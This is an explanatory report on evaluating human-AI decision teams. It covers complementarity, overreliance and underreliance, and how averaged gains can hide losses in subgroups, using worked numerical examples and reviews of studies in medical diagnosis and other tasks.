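# Evaluating human-AI teams when deference and model error vary across subgroups

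## What does it mean for a person and an AI to decide as a team?

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that together make one decision per case. The case might be a patient, a loan application or a suspicious message, and the AI's role can range from offering a suggestion to making the decision. Researchers who study these teams mostly ask whether the pair decides better than either member would alone.

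*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which general practitioners diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, with no patient to question and no history to read. The experiment used 364 images of 46 diseases. For each image, the doctor typed up to three possible diagnoses and then saw the disease that an image-recognition model suggested. The doctor could put the suggestion at the top of the list, add it to the list, or leave the list unchanged. On the eight main diseases, general practitioners named the right disease first in 13% of cases before seeing the suggestion and in 22% after. The model was right 47% of the time. The researchers also tested a version whose errors they had artificially corrected until it was right 84% of the time. With that version, general practitioners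 named the right disease first in about 31% of cases.

The comparison is unfair to the doctors because the model picked one of nine categories, while they typed free text and did not know which diseases would come up. It therefore does not establish that they failed to use most of the model's help. The experiment does show that the team's score depends on how often the model is right and how often the doctor accepts its suggestion, both when it is right and when it is wrong.

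### Two ways of working

In the skin experiment, a person looks at every case, sees the AI's answer as advice, and decides whether to adopt it, reject it or settle on something else.

In the other arrangement, the system decides most cases itself and hands the rest to a person. For example, a skin-image service would return a diagnosis for the photographs it could classify with confidence and send the doubtful ones to a dermatologist. The share of cases the system decides itself is called its coverage. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the usual version, the model passes on the case without sharing any of its information, so the person has no advice to follow or ignore. The team's performance then depends on which cases go to whom.

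*Deference*, which many researchers call reliance, means that a person adopts the AI's answer. *Deferral* means that the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. A system may defer many cases without anyone adopting its answers.

Deference can go wrong through overreliance, which is following wrong advice, or underreliance, which is rejecting right advice. The doctors whom Groh and colleagues tested rarely made the most harmful overreliance error, replacing a correct first diagnosis with a wrong suggestion from the model. They did so in fewer than 2% of observations where the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion and all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, generalists moved the suggestion to the top of their list 14% of the time. This did not reduce accuracy, since they were already wrong, but it could still send a patient towards the wrong treatment.

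### Scoring the person, the AI and the team

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the decision is right. A yes-or-no diagnosis can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a diagnosis of a disease the patient doesn't have, and a false negative is a failure to diagnose one the patient does have. Accuracy counts both errors equally, which can be very misleading. If one patient in a thousand has a disease, a doctor who never diagnoses it is 99.9% accurate while missing every case. Evaluators therefore often use a *loss*, a score that weights each error by how serious it is, with lower scores being better.

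A full evaluation scores three systems on the same cases: the person alone, the AI alone, and the team. *Complementarity* means that the team beats both of the others. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as

$$L_{\text{team}} < \min\{L_{\text{person}},\, L_{\text{AI}}\}$$

where each $L$ is the average loss over the whole set of cases. This gives only a yes or a no. Subtracting the team's loss from the smaller of the other two gives a signed quantity, which Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses to record how large the gain or shortfall is.

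Ferrario also uses a stricter benchmark, which takes the smaller of the person's and the AI's losses on each case and then averages them. A team that always chooses either the person's answer or the AI's can at best tie with it. This seems too strict as a pass mark for real teams, but it is useful as a ceiling because it is the score of an "oracle" that always knows whom to believe.

All these measures require the correct answer for every case, so evaluators can compute them only afterwards, too late to help a doctor decide. Sometimes the correct answer is never known because the outcome can be observed only if someone made a particular decision, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

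### Better than the person, or better than both

Many studies compare the team only with the person alone. That comparison makes sense where law, ethics or safety prevents the AI from acting alone, but it is a poor test of whether the person adds anything. If either could do the job alone, the team is worth using only if it outperforms the better of the two.

A team can outperform both the person and the AI because they make different mistakes. Amin and colleagues give an example in which a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. A flag from either one, considered alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy people are so numerous that most flags are false. If both flag the same patient, the chance rises to 83.1%, which is high enough to justify treatment when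 a single flag is not.

Better models make this second test harder to pass, and some arithmetic shows why. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two quantities. The *opportunity*, $\Omega$, is the share of cases where the person is right and the AI wrong. The *risk*, $R$, is the share where the AI is right and the person wrong. Suppose that the person always ends up with one of the two answers. Let $s$ be how often they stick to their own answer in the opportunity cases, and $t$ how often they stick to it in the risk cases. Then

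$$\text{team accuracy} = \text{AI accuracy} + s\,\Omega - t\,R$$

and the team beats the AI only if $s/t$ is greater than $R/\Omega$.

Shi and colleagues measured the opportunity and the risk on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. Unassisted people voting in groups of three were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%, so to improve on the model, people would have to keep their right answers about 1.2 times as often as their wrong ones.

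If the same people worked with a model that is right 90% of the time, the opportunity would be at most 10%, because the model is wrong only 10% of the time. Risk minus opportunity always equals the AI's lead, here 27.5 points, so with an opportunity of 10% the risk would be 37.5% and the required ratio 3.75. The ratio would be higher if the people also missed some of the questions that the model got wrong. Their own skill hasn't changed, but they would now have to be far better at telling the AI's errors from their own.

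Amin and colleagues reach a similar place from a theory of how people combine evidence. In their model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of the new information in it, minus a penalty for how badly the person uses it. A perfectly rational person never loses by seeing advice. Real people often commit what economists call correlation neglect: a radiologist treats the AI's opinion as independent confirmation even though both have looked at the same X-ray, and so counts the evidence twice. The outcome then depends on how far the two sources of information overlap:

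- With little overlap, the team is best at first, and the AI alone is best once it becomes strong enough.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse than they would be unaided. A stronger one helps, and a stronger one still does better alone.
- With high overlap, advice is never the best option, and the best decider switches straight from the person alone to the AI alone.

All three paths end with the AI deciding alone, but that result depends heavily on the assumption that people never learn to use the AI better. The model also greatly simplifies how a person behaves.

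Something like this shift has already happened in medicine. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health-related answers, doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. By April 2025, newer models working without human help outscored doctors.

### What the experiments found

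The best-known synthesis is now mainly of historical interest, because most of its systems predate generative AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. Measured by Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of the person and the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

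That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues. Both tasks used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. People classified birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The experiments did not test that directly, though it fits the arithmetic above.

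The latest update suggests that the shortfall is not limited to older technology, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it disappears when the earlier analysis covers only the studies from 2022–23. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI and extract their results. In the 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers collected by October 2026, teams again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again fell short of the better member (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall to 0.20, and the human checks on the agents' work were small, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size. Only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of this literature cannot be used to test for complementarity.

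*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues) reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025 and found that they also defined effectiveness inconsistently. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies of doctors working with language models, but could pool only two on diagnostic accuracy. The pooled estimate is higher for the team than for the doctor alone, but its confidence interval runs from a twelfth of the doctor's accuracy to more than thirty times it, so it doesn't establish which is more accurate. Teams did not consistently outperform the AI alone.

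Human-AI teams may have fallen short in past experiments because participants had little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 synthesis and found only ten in which participants learned whether an answer had been correct. The typical participant saw 30 cases in one session, which is little time to learn when an AI is reliable. When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the team did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3), though it rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. No experiment in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

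The large study by Shi and colleagues shows most clearly how a team can miss its potential gains. An oracle that always picked the correct answer when either the people or Sonnet had it would have scored 78.0%, more than twelve points above either alone, so the two make different mistakes. When people saw the model's three most likely answers, their overall accuracy was almost unchanged at 61.7%, but on questions the model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their answers had become more like the model's, including its wrong ones, although the comparison is observational and the advice may not explain all of the drop. Automatic rules for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's did no better. Across 260 configurations, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the two alone.

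Such rules sometimes work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that choosing between human and AI answers by confidence reached 90.3% accuracy on a fact-checking task, above either alone. But AI assistance stopped helping the human raters as they gained practice and their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) applied a similar rule to more varied material and gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone.

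Results are better when a formula combines human and AI judgements made independently, so that nobody has to decide whom to believe. Berger and colleagues describe these gains as well documented. In medicine, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models outperformed groups of only people or only AI models. The gains depend on people and AI making sufficiently different errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions for how different the errors must be, and finds that current models do not meet them across a range of forecasting benchmarks.

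### Subgroups of cases and subgroups of users

Nearly all these figures are averages over both cases and people. A *subgroup of cases* is a defined set of the team's cases, such as photographs of dark skin, and a *subgroup of users* is a defined set of the people deciding, such as generalists as opposed to dermatologists.

The distinction helps trace a difference to its cause. If generalists and dermatologists see the same images with the same suggestions, the model's error rate is the same for both, so any difference in what they gain must come from what they already knew and how they used the advice. Between photographs of light and dark skin, the model's error rate can differ as well. The two kinds of subgroup also intersect, so generalists diagnosing dark skin can perform differently from generalists overall and from dermatologists looking at the same photographs. The standard definition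 of complementarity uses losses averaged over the whole dataset, so a team can satisfy it while failing in a subgroup, as Ferrario and colleagues warn.

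## How can a gain on average hide a loss in one group?

AI advice matters mostly when the person and the AI disagree. When the person changes their answer in response, the change may correct a mistake or introduce one, and the team does better than the person alone if corrections outnumber new mistakes. This can be true on average even if new mistakes outnumber corrections in a small group, because a small group has little effect on the average.

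### Counting corrections and new mistakes

Take a decision with two options, such as whether or not a patient has a disease. The person answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final one. Assume that they keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. Any group then contains four kinds of case:

- The person and the AI are both right, so the final answer is right.
- They are both wrong, so the final answer is wrong.
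- The person is wrong and the AI is right. Let $F$, for fixable, be the share of such cases, and $r$ how often the person switches to the right advice.
- The person is right and the AI is wrong. Let $S$, for spoilable, be the share of such cases, and $w$ how often the person switches to the wrong advice.

Advice adds $rF$ to the share of right answers, takes away $wS$, and changes nothing else. So

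$$\text{team accuracy} = \text{person's accuracy} + rF - wS$$

Someone who always followed the AI would have $r = w = 1$, so the AI's accuracy equals the person's unaided accuracy plus $F - S$. Shi and colleagues call $F$ "risk" and $S$ "opportunity", names that suit a comparison with the AI instead of the person. The identity only counts cases, so it holds exactly in every group if all its quantities come from that group.

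The identity depends on the two assumptions. With more than two options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers, and the disagreement may lead the person to reconsider and find the right one. People may also abandon a right answer after the AI confirms it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists all eight combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and right or wrong final answer. The identity leaves out two: both partners wrong but the final answer right, and both right but the final answer wrong. These should be rare in yes-or-no tasks, and evaluators can check by recording the first answer, the advice and the final answer.

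Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures that correspond to the switching rates: "relative AI reliance" is $r$, and "relative self-reliance" is $1 - w$. Evaluators need to record each person's first answer because otherwise they cannot tell whether the person adopted the AI's answer or would have given it anyway. However, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people in many real jobs see the AI's answer from the start, and that committing to a first answer may anchor them to it. Switching rates from an experiment could therefore understate how far people follow the same advice at work.

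In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right on half of the reviews. People who saw only the AI's verdict switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1%, and their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. People who also saw which words had influenced the AI switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6%, and their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. The first group kept 72% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same people also kept 70% of their wrong answers when the advice was right, so they seem mainly to have been reluctant to switch.

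*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a more successful team, in which people checked legal requirements with an AI assistant. They caught most of its wrong recommendations, and the losses from following the rest were smaller than the gains from its right recommendations.

### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of cases belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority, and that the person is equally accurate in both.

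| | Majority | Minority | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Person wrong, AI right ($F$) | 12% | 6% | 11.4% |
| Person right, AI wrong ($S$) | 8% | 20% | 9.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 66.0% | 82.2% |
| Switches to right advice ($r$) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Switches to wrong advice ($w$) | 30% | 50% | 34% |
| Team | 87.2% | 74.8% | 86.0% |

Overall, the team beats both the person and the AI, so it meets the standard definition of complementarity. But accuracy in the minority group falls by 5.2 percentage points. In 10,000 decisions, the majority would get 648 more right answers than before and the minority 52 fewer. A reader who saw only the last column would also miss that people adopt wrong advice half the time in the minority group, compared with about a third of the time overall.

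The AI makes more mistakes in the minority group, as models often do in groups with few training examples, and people are more likely to follow those mistakes. If people switched at the majority's rates, the team would score 80 + 0.8 × 6 − 0.3 × 20 = 78.8%, a loss of 1.2 points. The other 4.0 points of the loss come from the greater overreliance.

How much of the difference between the groups is attributed to the model and how much to the people depends on where the comparison starts. If people in the majority also followed wrong advice half the time, the loss there would be only 1.6 points, and the majority would still gain 5.6. Following wrong advice at the same rate does more damage where the AI is more often misleading.

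Advice helps a group only if $r/w$ is greater than $S/F$. In the majority, $S/F$ is 0.67, so advice would help even people who followed it at random. In the minority, $S/F$ is 3.3, but people switch to right advice only 1.6 times as readily as to wrong advice, so advice hurts them. If they still accepted 80% of the right advice, they would benefit only if they accepted less than 24% of the wrong advice.

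Some algebra separates how much people follow the AI from how well they tell its good answers from its bad ones:

$$rF - wS = \frac{r+w}{2}\,(F - S) + \frac{r-w}{2}\,(F + S)$$

The first term on the right is what people would gain by following advice at their average rate whether it was right or wrong. The second is what they gain by following right advice more often than wrong advice. The terms are 2.2 and 5.0 points in the majority, and −9.1 and 3.9 points in the minority. People show some judgement in the minority, but too little to make up for following an AI that is 14 points less accurate than they are. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related separation by comparing people with a perfectly rational decision-maker facing the same task.

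In a simulation in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a rule that corrected people's level of trust recovered about 2.6 points of accuracy with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one. If this result carries over to groups, the same correction could help the group for which the AI is strong and do little for the other.

### Measures for each group

The identity suggests several things to report:

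- The gain in a group is the team's accuracy minus the person's, or $rF - wS$.
- Worst-group accuracy is the team's accuracy in the group where it is lowest.
- The gap is the difference between the team's highest and lowest group accuracy.
- The overreliance rate in a group is $w$, and the underreliance rate is $1 - r$.

These can point in different directions, as three sets of invented results show. Each arrow runs from the person alone to the team.

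| | Majority | Minority | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80 → 87.2 | 80 → 74.8 | 80 → 74.8 | 0 → 12.4 |
| Both groups gain | 80 → 90 | 60 → 65 | 60 → 65 | 20 → 25 |
| Minority starts ahead | 80 → 84 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 84 | 10 → 1 |

When both groups gain, the gap can still widen. In the last row, the average and worst-group accuracy both improve and the gap almost disappears, but the minority loses five points. Only the gain per group shows that loss. It is the best measure of whether advice has harmed anyone, although it doesn't show how well a group was doing to begin with. The simplest solution is to publish each group's accuracy with and without advice, since readers can calculate the gain, the gap and the worst-group accuracy from those figures.

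Accuracy alone does not show how people used the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues show that people advised by an AI that is right 70% of the time can reach 60% accuracy in opposite ways. They might follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, and reject many other correct ones. Or they might follow 90% and reject only correct ones. If one group of users did the first and another did the second, their accuracy would be the same, but the first group would need to accept more advice and the second would need to choose much better what to reject.

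Another problem with reliance rates is that researchers define them differently. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used measures like $r$ and $w$, while another ten used an older approach based on final decisions. For example, *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as how often the final decision matches the AI's among all cases where the AI is wrong. That includes cases where the person had already made the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that one cannot infer reliance from a case where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

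The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In the worked example, the overreliance rate $w$ is 30% for the majority and 50% for the minority, but the older definition gives 65% and 71%, so the groups look much more alike. If the minority's $w$ were 35%, the older definition would give 62% for the minority and 65% for the majority, reversing their order. The older definition also distorts underreliance. People reject 20% of the useful advice in both groups, but as a share of all cases where the AI is right, those rejections are 2.9% for the majority and 1.8% for the minority.

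A group with a high overreliance rate can also have a small loss. The loss is $wS$, so a group that adopts half of all wrong advice loses only one percentage point if the AI contradicts a right answer in 2% of cases.

### Three ways to fail a group

Advice can help one group less than another. If it raises accuracy from 80% to 90% for one group and from 60% to 65% for another, neither group is worse off, but the gap between them grows from 20 to 25 percentage points.

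An absolute loss is more serious. It occurs when the team does worse in a group than the person did alone, as in the minority group of the worked example. Patients in that group would have been better off without the advice.

The remaining possibility is that the team does no better than its stronger member. If the person scores 70% in a group, the AI 85% and the team 80%, the AI's advice has raised the person's score by ten points. But this is still a failure wherever the AI could have decided alone, because the team scored five points lower than the AI.

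If a team does worse than the person alone, which is an absolute loss, it also does worse than its better partner, because that partner is at least as good as the person. A smaller gain in one group implies neither problem, and the team may still outperform both partners in that group. Reports of subgroup results should therefore state which failure they found, since "the minority benefited less" could describe either a smaller improvement or actual harm.

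A team can even beat both partners on average without beating both in any one group. Suppose the person scores 90% in one group and 70% in another of equal size, the AI scores 70% and 90%, and the team scores 88% in both. The team averages 88%, and each partner averages 80%. But the better partner in each group scores 90%, and the first group's score is two points lower with the team than with the person alone.

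### Does complementarity require someone to lose?

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved that a loss of this kind is hard to avoid under certain conditions. They group cases into "regimes" by how large an error the person and the algorithm each tend to make. They assume that the team's loss in a regime depends only on the person's and the algorithm's losses there, and lies between them.

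In the example, a doctor and an algorithm grade a disease's severity from 0 to 5, and the loss is how many grades off they are on average. Each regime contains half the patient records.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Regime 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor sensibly gives the algorithm 75% of the weight in regime 1 and only 25% in regime 2. With these weights, the team's average loss is lower than that of the doctor or the algorithm alone. But the doctor was already good at regime 2, and giving the algorithm even 25% of the weight there raises the loss from 0.35 to 0.46.

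The general result takes only a few steps. Write $h_i$ for the person's loss in regime $i$, $a_i$ for the algorithm's, and $\lambda_i$ for the weight on the person, between 0 and 1. The team's loss is

$$c_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,a_i$$

Suppose every regime benefits, so that $c_i < h_i$ everywhere. Since the team's loss $c_i$ is a weighted average of the person's loss $h_i$ and the algorithm's loss $a_i$, it can be below $h_i$ only if $a_i$ is too. The team's loss is then never below the algorithm's in any regime, so it cannot be lower on average. A team that benefits every regime therefore cannot achieve complementarity.

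Donahue and colleagues say in their introduction that this means at least one group does worse than under the person alone. The proof shows only that at least one regime does no better. If the doctor in the example always ignored the algorithm in regime 2 and always followed it in regime 1, the losses would be 0.35 and 0.20. The average would fall to 0.275, and neither regime would do worse than under the doctor alone. People are unlikely to manage such a clean division, so the stronger claim may often be true in practice, although the proof doesn't establish it.

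A regime is also different from a social group, which can include patients from both regimes. Among patients with dark skin, for example, the doctor will handle some cases better and the algorithm will handle others better. With the numbers in the table, any group with more than about 13% of its records in regime 1 gains from the algorithm on average. Two groups with different mixtures could both gain comfortably on average while the regime 2 patients in each did worse. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that algorithmic support improved decisions especially for disadvantaged groups.

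The result depends heavily on the assumption that the team's loss lies between its partners' losses. This assumption fits people who know roughly which kinds of case the AI is good at but cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones within a kind. For yes-or-no decisions, such people have $r = w$, and the identity then puts the team's accuracy between the two partners' accuracies. People who can tell right advice from wrong may do better than both partners, as the majority does in the worked example, with 87.2% accuracy against 80% and 84%. If the minority there adopted 20% of wrong advice instead of 50%, its accuracy would be 80.8%. Both groups would then gain, and the team would still beat both partners overall. So the result does not mean that any particular group must lose, but a loss is more likely when people have only a general sense of the AI's strengths.

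Complementarity also tends to come with uneven performance. Donahue and colleagues compare the table above with a milder version, in which the doctor's losses in the two regimes are 1.00 and 0.50 and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. The averages and the weights are unchanged, but the team's average loss is now 0.53, worse than the algorithm's alone. A team has more to gain when each partner is very good at some things and very bad at others, which is also when misplaced trust does the most harm.

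The gap between regimes can still shrink or grow. In the table it shrinks from 0.80 for the doctor and 0.60 for the algorithm to 0.02 for the team, even though regime 2 is worse off. In another of their examples, with three regimes, the team again beats both partners on average, but its gap is slightly larger than either partner's. They prove that the team's gap cannot exceed the larger of its partners' gaps if the person is the better partner in the team's best regime and the algorithm is the better partner in its worst, or the reverse. An evaluator can check this condition with figures from two regimes, but meeting it does not rule out an absolute loss.

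### Why no fixed rule is safe

If people misjudge when to trust the AI, a formula might combine the two opinions better. Suppose the person and the AI each give calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, 80% of the cases to which the AI assigns 80% turn out to be positive. This is a strong assumption, especially about people. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) asked whether any fixed rule for turning such probabilities into a yes or a no is safe to use everywhere.

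They call a rule "reliable" if it is never less accurate than the *worse* partner, whatever the cases are like, which is a low standard of safety. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same partner. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the more confident partner are all unreliable by this standard, because in some situations each is less accurate than every partner alone.

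The invented example below shows how the theorem applies to subgroups. Each group contains 100 patients, and the partners' probabilities follow the same pattern in both groups.

| Person's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | Patients | Ill, majority | Ill, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 80% | 30% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | 80% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 40 | 5 | 15 |

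In both groups, the person and the AI are each calibrated and correct for 75 of 100 patients. A rule averages their two probabilities and diagnoses the disease if the result is above 50%. The partners disagree on 20 patients in each group, and the average for those patients is 55%, so the rule diagnoses the disease in all of them. In the majority, all 20 are ill, and the rule is correct for 85 patients in total. In the minority, none of the 20 is ill, and the rule is correct for 65. If the majority makes up 90% of cases, the rule's overall accuracy is 83%, eight points above either partner alone, while accuracy in the minority falls by ten points.

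Auditing the person and the AI separately would reveal no problem here, even if the audit checked accuracy and calibration within each group. The groups differ in how cases turn out when the person and the AI disagree. A probability of 80% is correct on average over all the cases that receive it, but it may be far off in those where the other partner gives 30%.

The proof uses the same idea. For each partner that a rule sometimes overrules, Peng and colleagues construct a set of cases in which overruling that partner is a mistake and the rule does no better than any of the other partners. Mixing the sets for all the partners makes the rule do worse than every one of them. This works against any rule except one that always follows the same partner.

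One useful exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated partner that is completely certain, because the other partner's judgment cannot change the answer. One partner could then make the decisions, and the other could step in only for obvious errors. In tennis, for example, an automated system can make the line calls it is certain about. Even a probability of 95% is not enough, because it may be badly wrong among the cases where the partners disagree.

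The theorem rules out a guarantee across all possible situations, but a particular rule may still work well on the cases a hospital sees. The theorem covers only yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy. If evaluators instead score the probabilities by squared error, averaging them never does worse than the worse partner. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two options.

A rule can do better only if the person's and the AI's errors are independent, which nobody can guarantee, or if there are data on how cases turn out for each combination of the two partners' predictions. A rule learned from such data on the minority would answer "healthy" whenever the partners disagree, and would be right about 85 patients instead of 65. The same rule would be right about only 65 patients in the majority. So the data have to come from each group, because a rule learned from pooled data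 will mostly reflect the majority.

Later methods do use data of this kind. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes one that returns a set of possible answers instead of a single decision. The method is designed to avoid undoing people's correct answers, and in the paper's tests its sets outperformed those of either partner alone. But in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that existing ways of combining predictions can lose the person's calibration even when both partners start out calibrated. Handing each case to one partner avoids that problem, but the system that assigns the cases has to learn where each partner is better. This may be impossible if the person relies on information that the system cannot observe, such as what a patient said in the consulting room.

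## Why do models err more where data are sparse?

In the worked example, the AI is right in 84% of majority cases but only 66% of minority cases. The usual explanation for such a difference is a shortage of data. A model learns from examples with known answers and predicts a new case from the examples that resemble it. *Data density* is the number of training examples close to a given case. Where density is low, the model has to rely on examples further away.

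In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) turns this idea into a formula to explain why AI systems can answer one question well and fail on another that looks almost the same. The model is deliberately simple, and its exact numbers shouldn't be taken literally. But it shows how error depends on data density, and why an average can mislead someone deciding whether to use a tool.

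### Error inside a gap

Gans represents all possible cases as points on a line, with similar cases close together. Each case has a correct answer, which is a number. Gans assumes that these answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path on which the difference between the answers at two points has a mean of zero and a variance equal to the distance between them. Neighbouring cases therefore tend to have similar answers, and the answers can differ more as the distance grows.

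The AI has the correct answer at some scattered points and must fill in the rest. For a case $x$ between known points $a$ and $b$, the best prediction lies on the straight line joining the two known answers. It gives weight $u = (b-x)/(b-a)$ to the answer at $a$ and weight $v = (x-a)/(b-a)$ to the answer at $b$. Since $u + v = 1$, the error is

$$Y(x) - uY(a) - vY(b) = u\,[Y(x) - Y(a)] - v\,[Y(b) - Y(x)]$$

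where $Y$ is the correct answer. The two differences in brackets are independent and have variances $x-a$ and $b-x$, so the variance of the error is

$$\sigma^2(x) = u^2(x-a) + v^2(b-x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error variance is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two adjacent known points. In a gap from 0 to 4, it is about 0.1 at $x = 0.1$ and 1 at $x = 2$. Its average over a gap of length $X$ is $X/6$.

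### The inspection paradox

Suppose the known points are scattered at random with an average density of $\lambda$ points per unit of distance. The average gap between them is then $1/\lambda$. The expected error is $1/(3\lambda)$, twice the result of substituting this average gap for $X$ in $X/6$.

Counting every gap equally is a mistake because long gaps contain more cases. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans. Weighted by distance walked, the average span is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

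With randomly scattered points, the effect is larger. The chance that a case falls in a gap of a given length is proportional to that length, so the average gap around a random case is $E[X^2]/E[X]$. The gaps follow an exponential distribution, for which $E[X^2] = 2/\lambda^2$, and the result is $2/\lambda$. Another way to see it is to start from a random case and look in both directions. The nearest known point is $1/\lambda$ away on average to the right and $1/\lambda$ to the left, which makes $2/\lambda$ in total. The expected error is therefore

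$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{2}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{3\lambda}$$

Spacing the known points evenly would remove the paradox and halve the expected error without adding any points. More generally, the expected error is $(1 + CV^2)/(6\lambda)$, where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. If a tool's knowledge is randomly scattered, a benchmark that takes one question from each gap, regardless of width, will measure only half the expected error that users will encounter.

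### Adopting a tool blind

Gans scores each use of the AI as $1 - \sigma^2(x)/q$, compared with zero for doing without it. Here $q$ is the error variance the user can tolerate, which is higher when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch. A "blind" user cannot tell which cases lie in wide gaps, and so has to accept the tool for every case or for none. Such a user should adopt it only if

$$q \geq \frac{1}{3\lambda}$$

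Someone who used the average gap instead might adopt a tool with twice the error they can tolerate. A blind adopter follows all advice, right or wrong, so $r = w = 1$ in the last section's notation.

A user who could see $\sigma^2(x)$ for each case would do better by using the AI only where the error variance is below $q$. Even a very sparse tool would help that user, because some cases always lie near a known point. Real confidence scores are noisier than $\sigma^2(x)$, and a system that decides which cases to hand to a person has to estimate its uncertainty from the same sparse data.

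### Two groups with one average

Gans keeps the density constant along the line but mentions varying it as a natural extension. The following two-group example is invented for this report. Each group occupies its own stretch of the line, and the user tolerates an error variance of 0.1.

| | Majority | Minority | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Density of known points ($\lambda$) | 10 | 1 | |
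| Expected error, $1/(3\lambda)$ | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.063 |
| Passes the test at 0.1? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cases with error variance below 0.1 | 96% | 22% | 89% |

A user who knows only the overall expected error of 0.063 adopts the tool for everyone, even though the minority's expected error is more than three times what the user tolerates. The overall error would exceed that tolerance only if the minority made up more than 22% of all cases. A user who could see the uncertainty of each case would still use the tool for about a fifth of minority cases, so withholding it from the whole group would lose its benefit in those cases.

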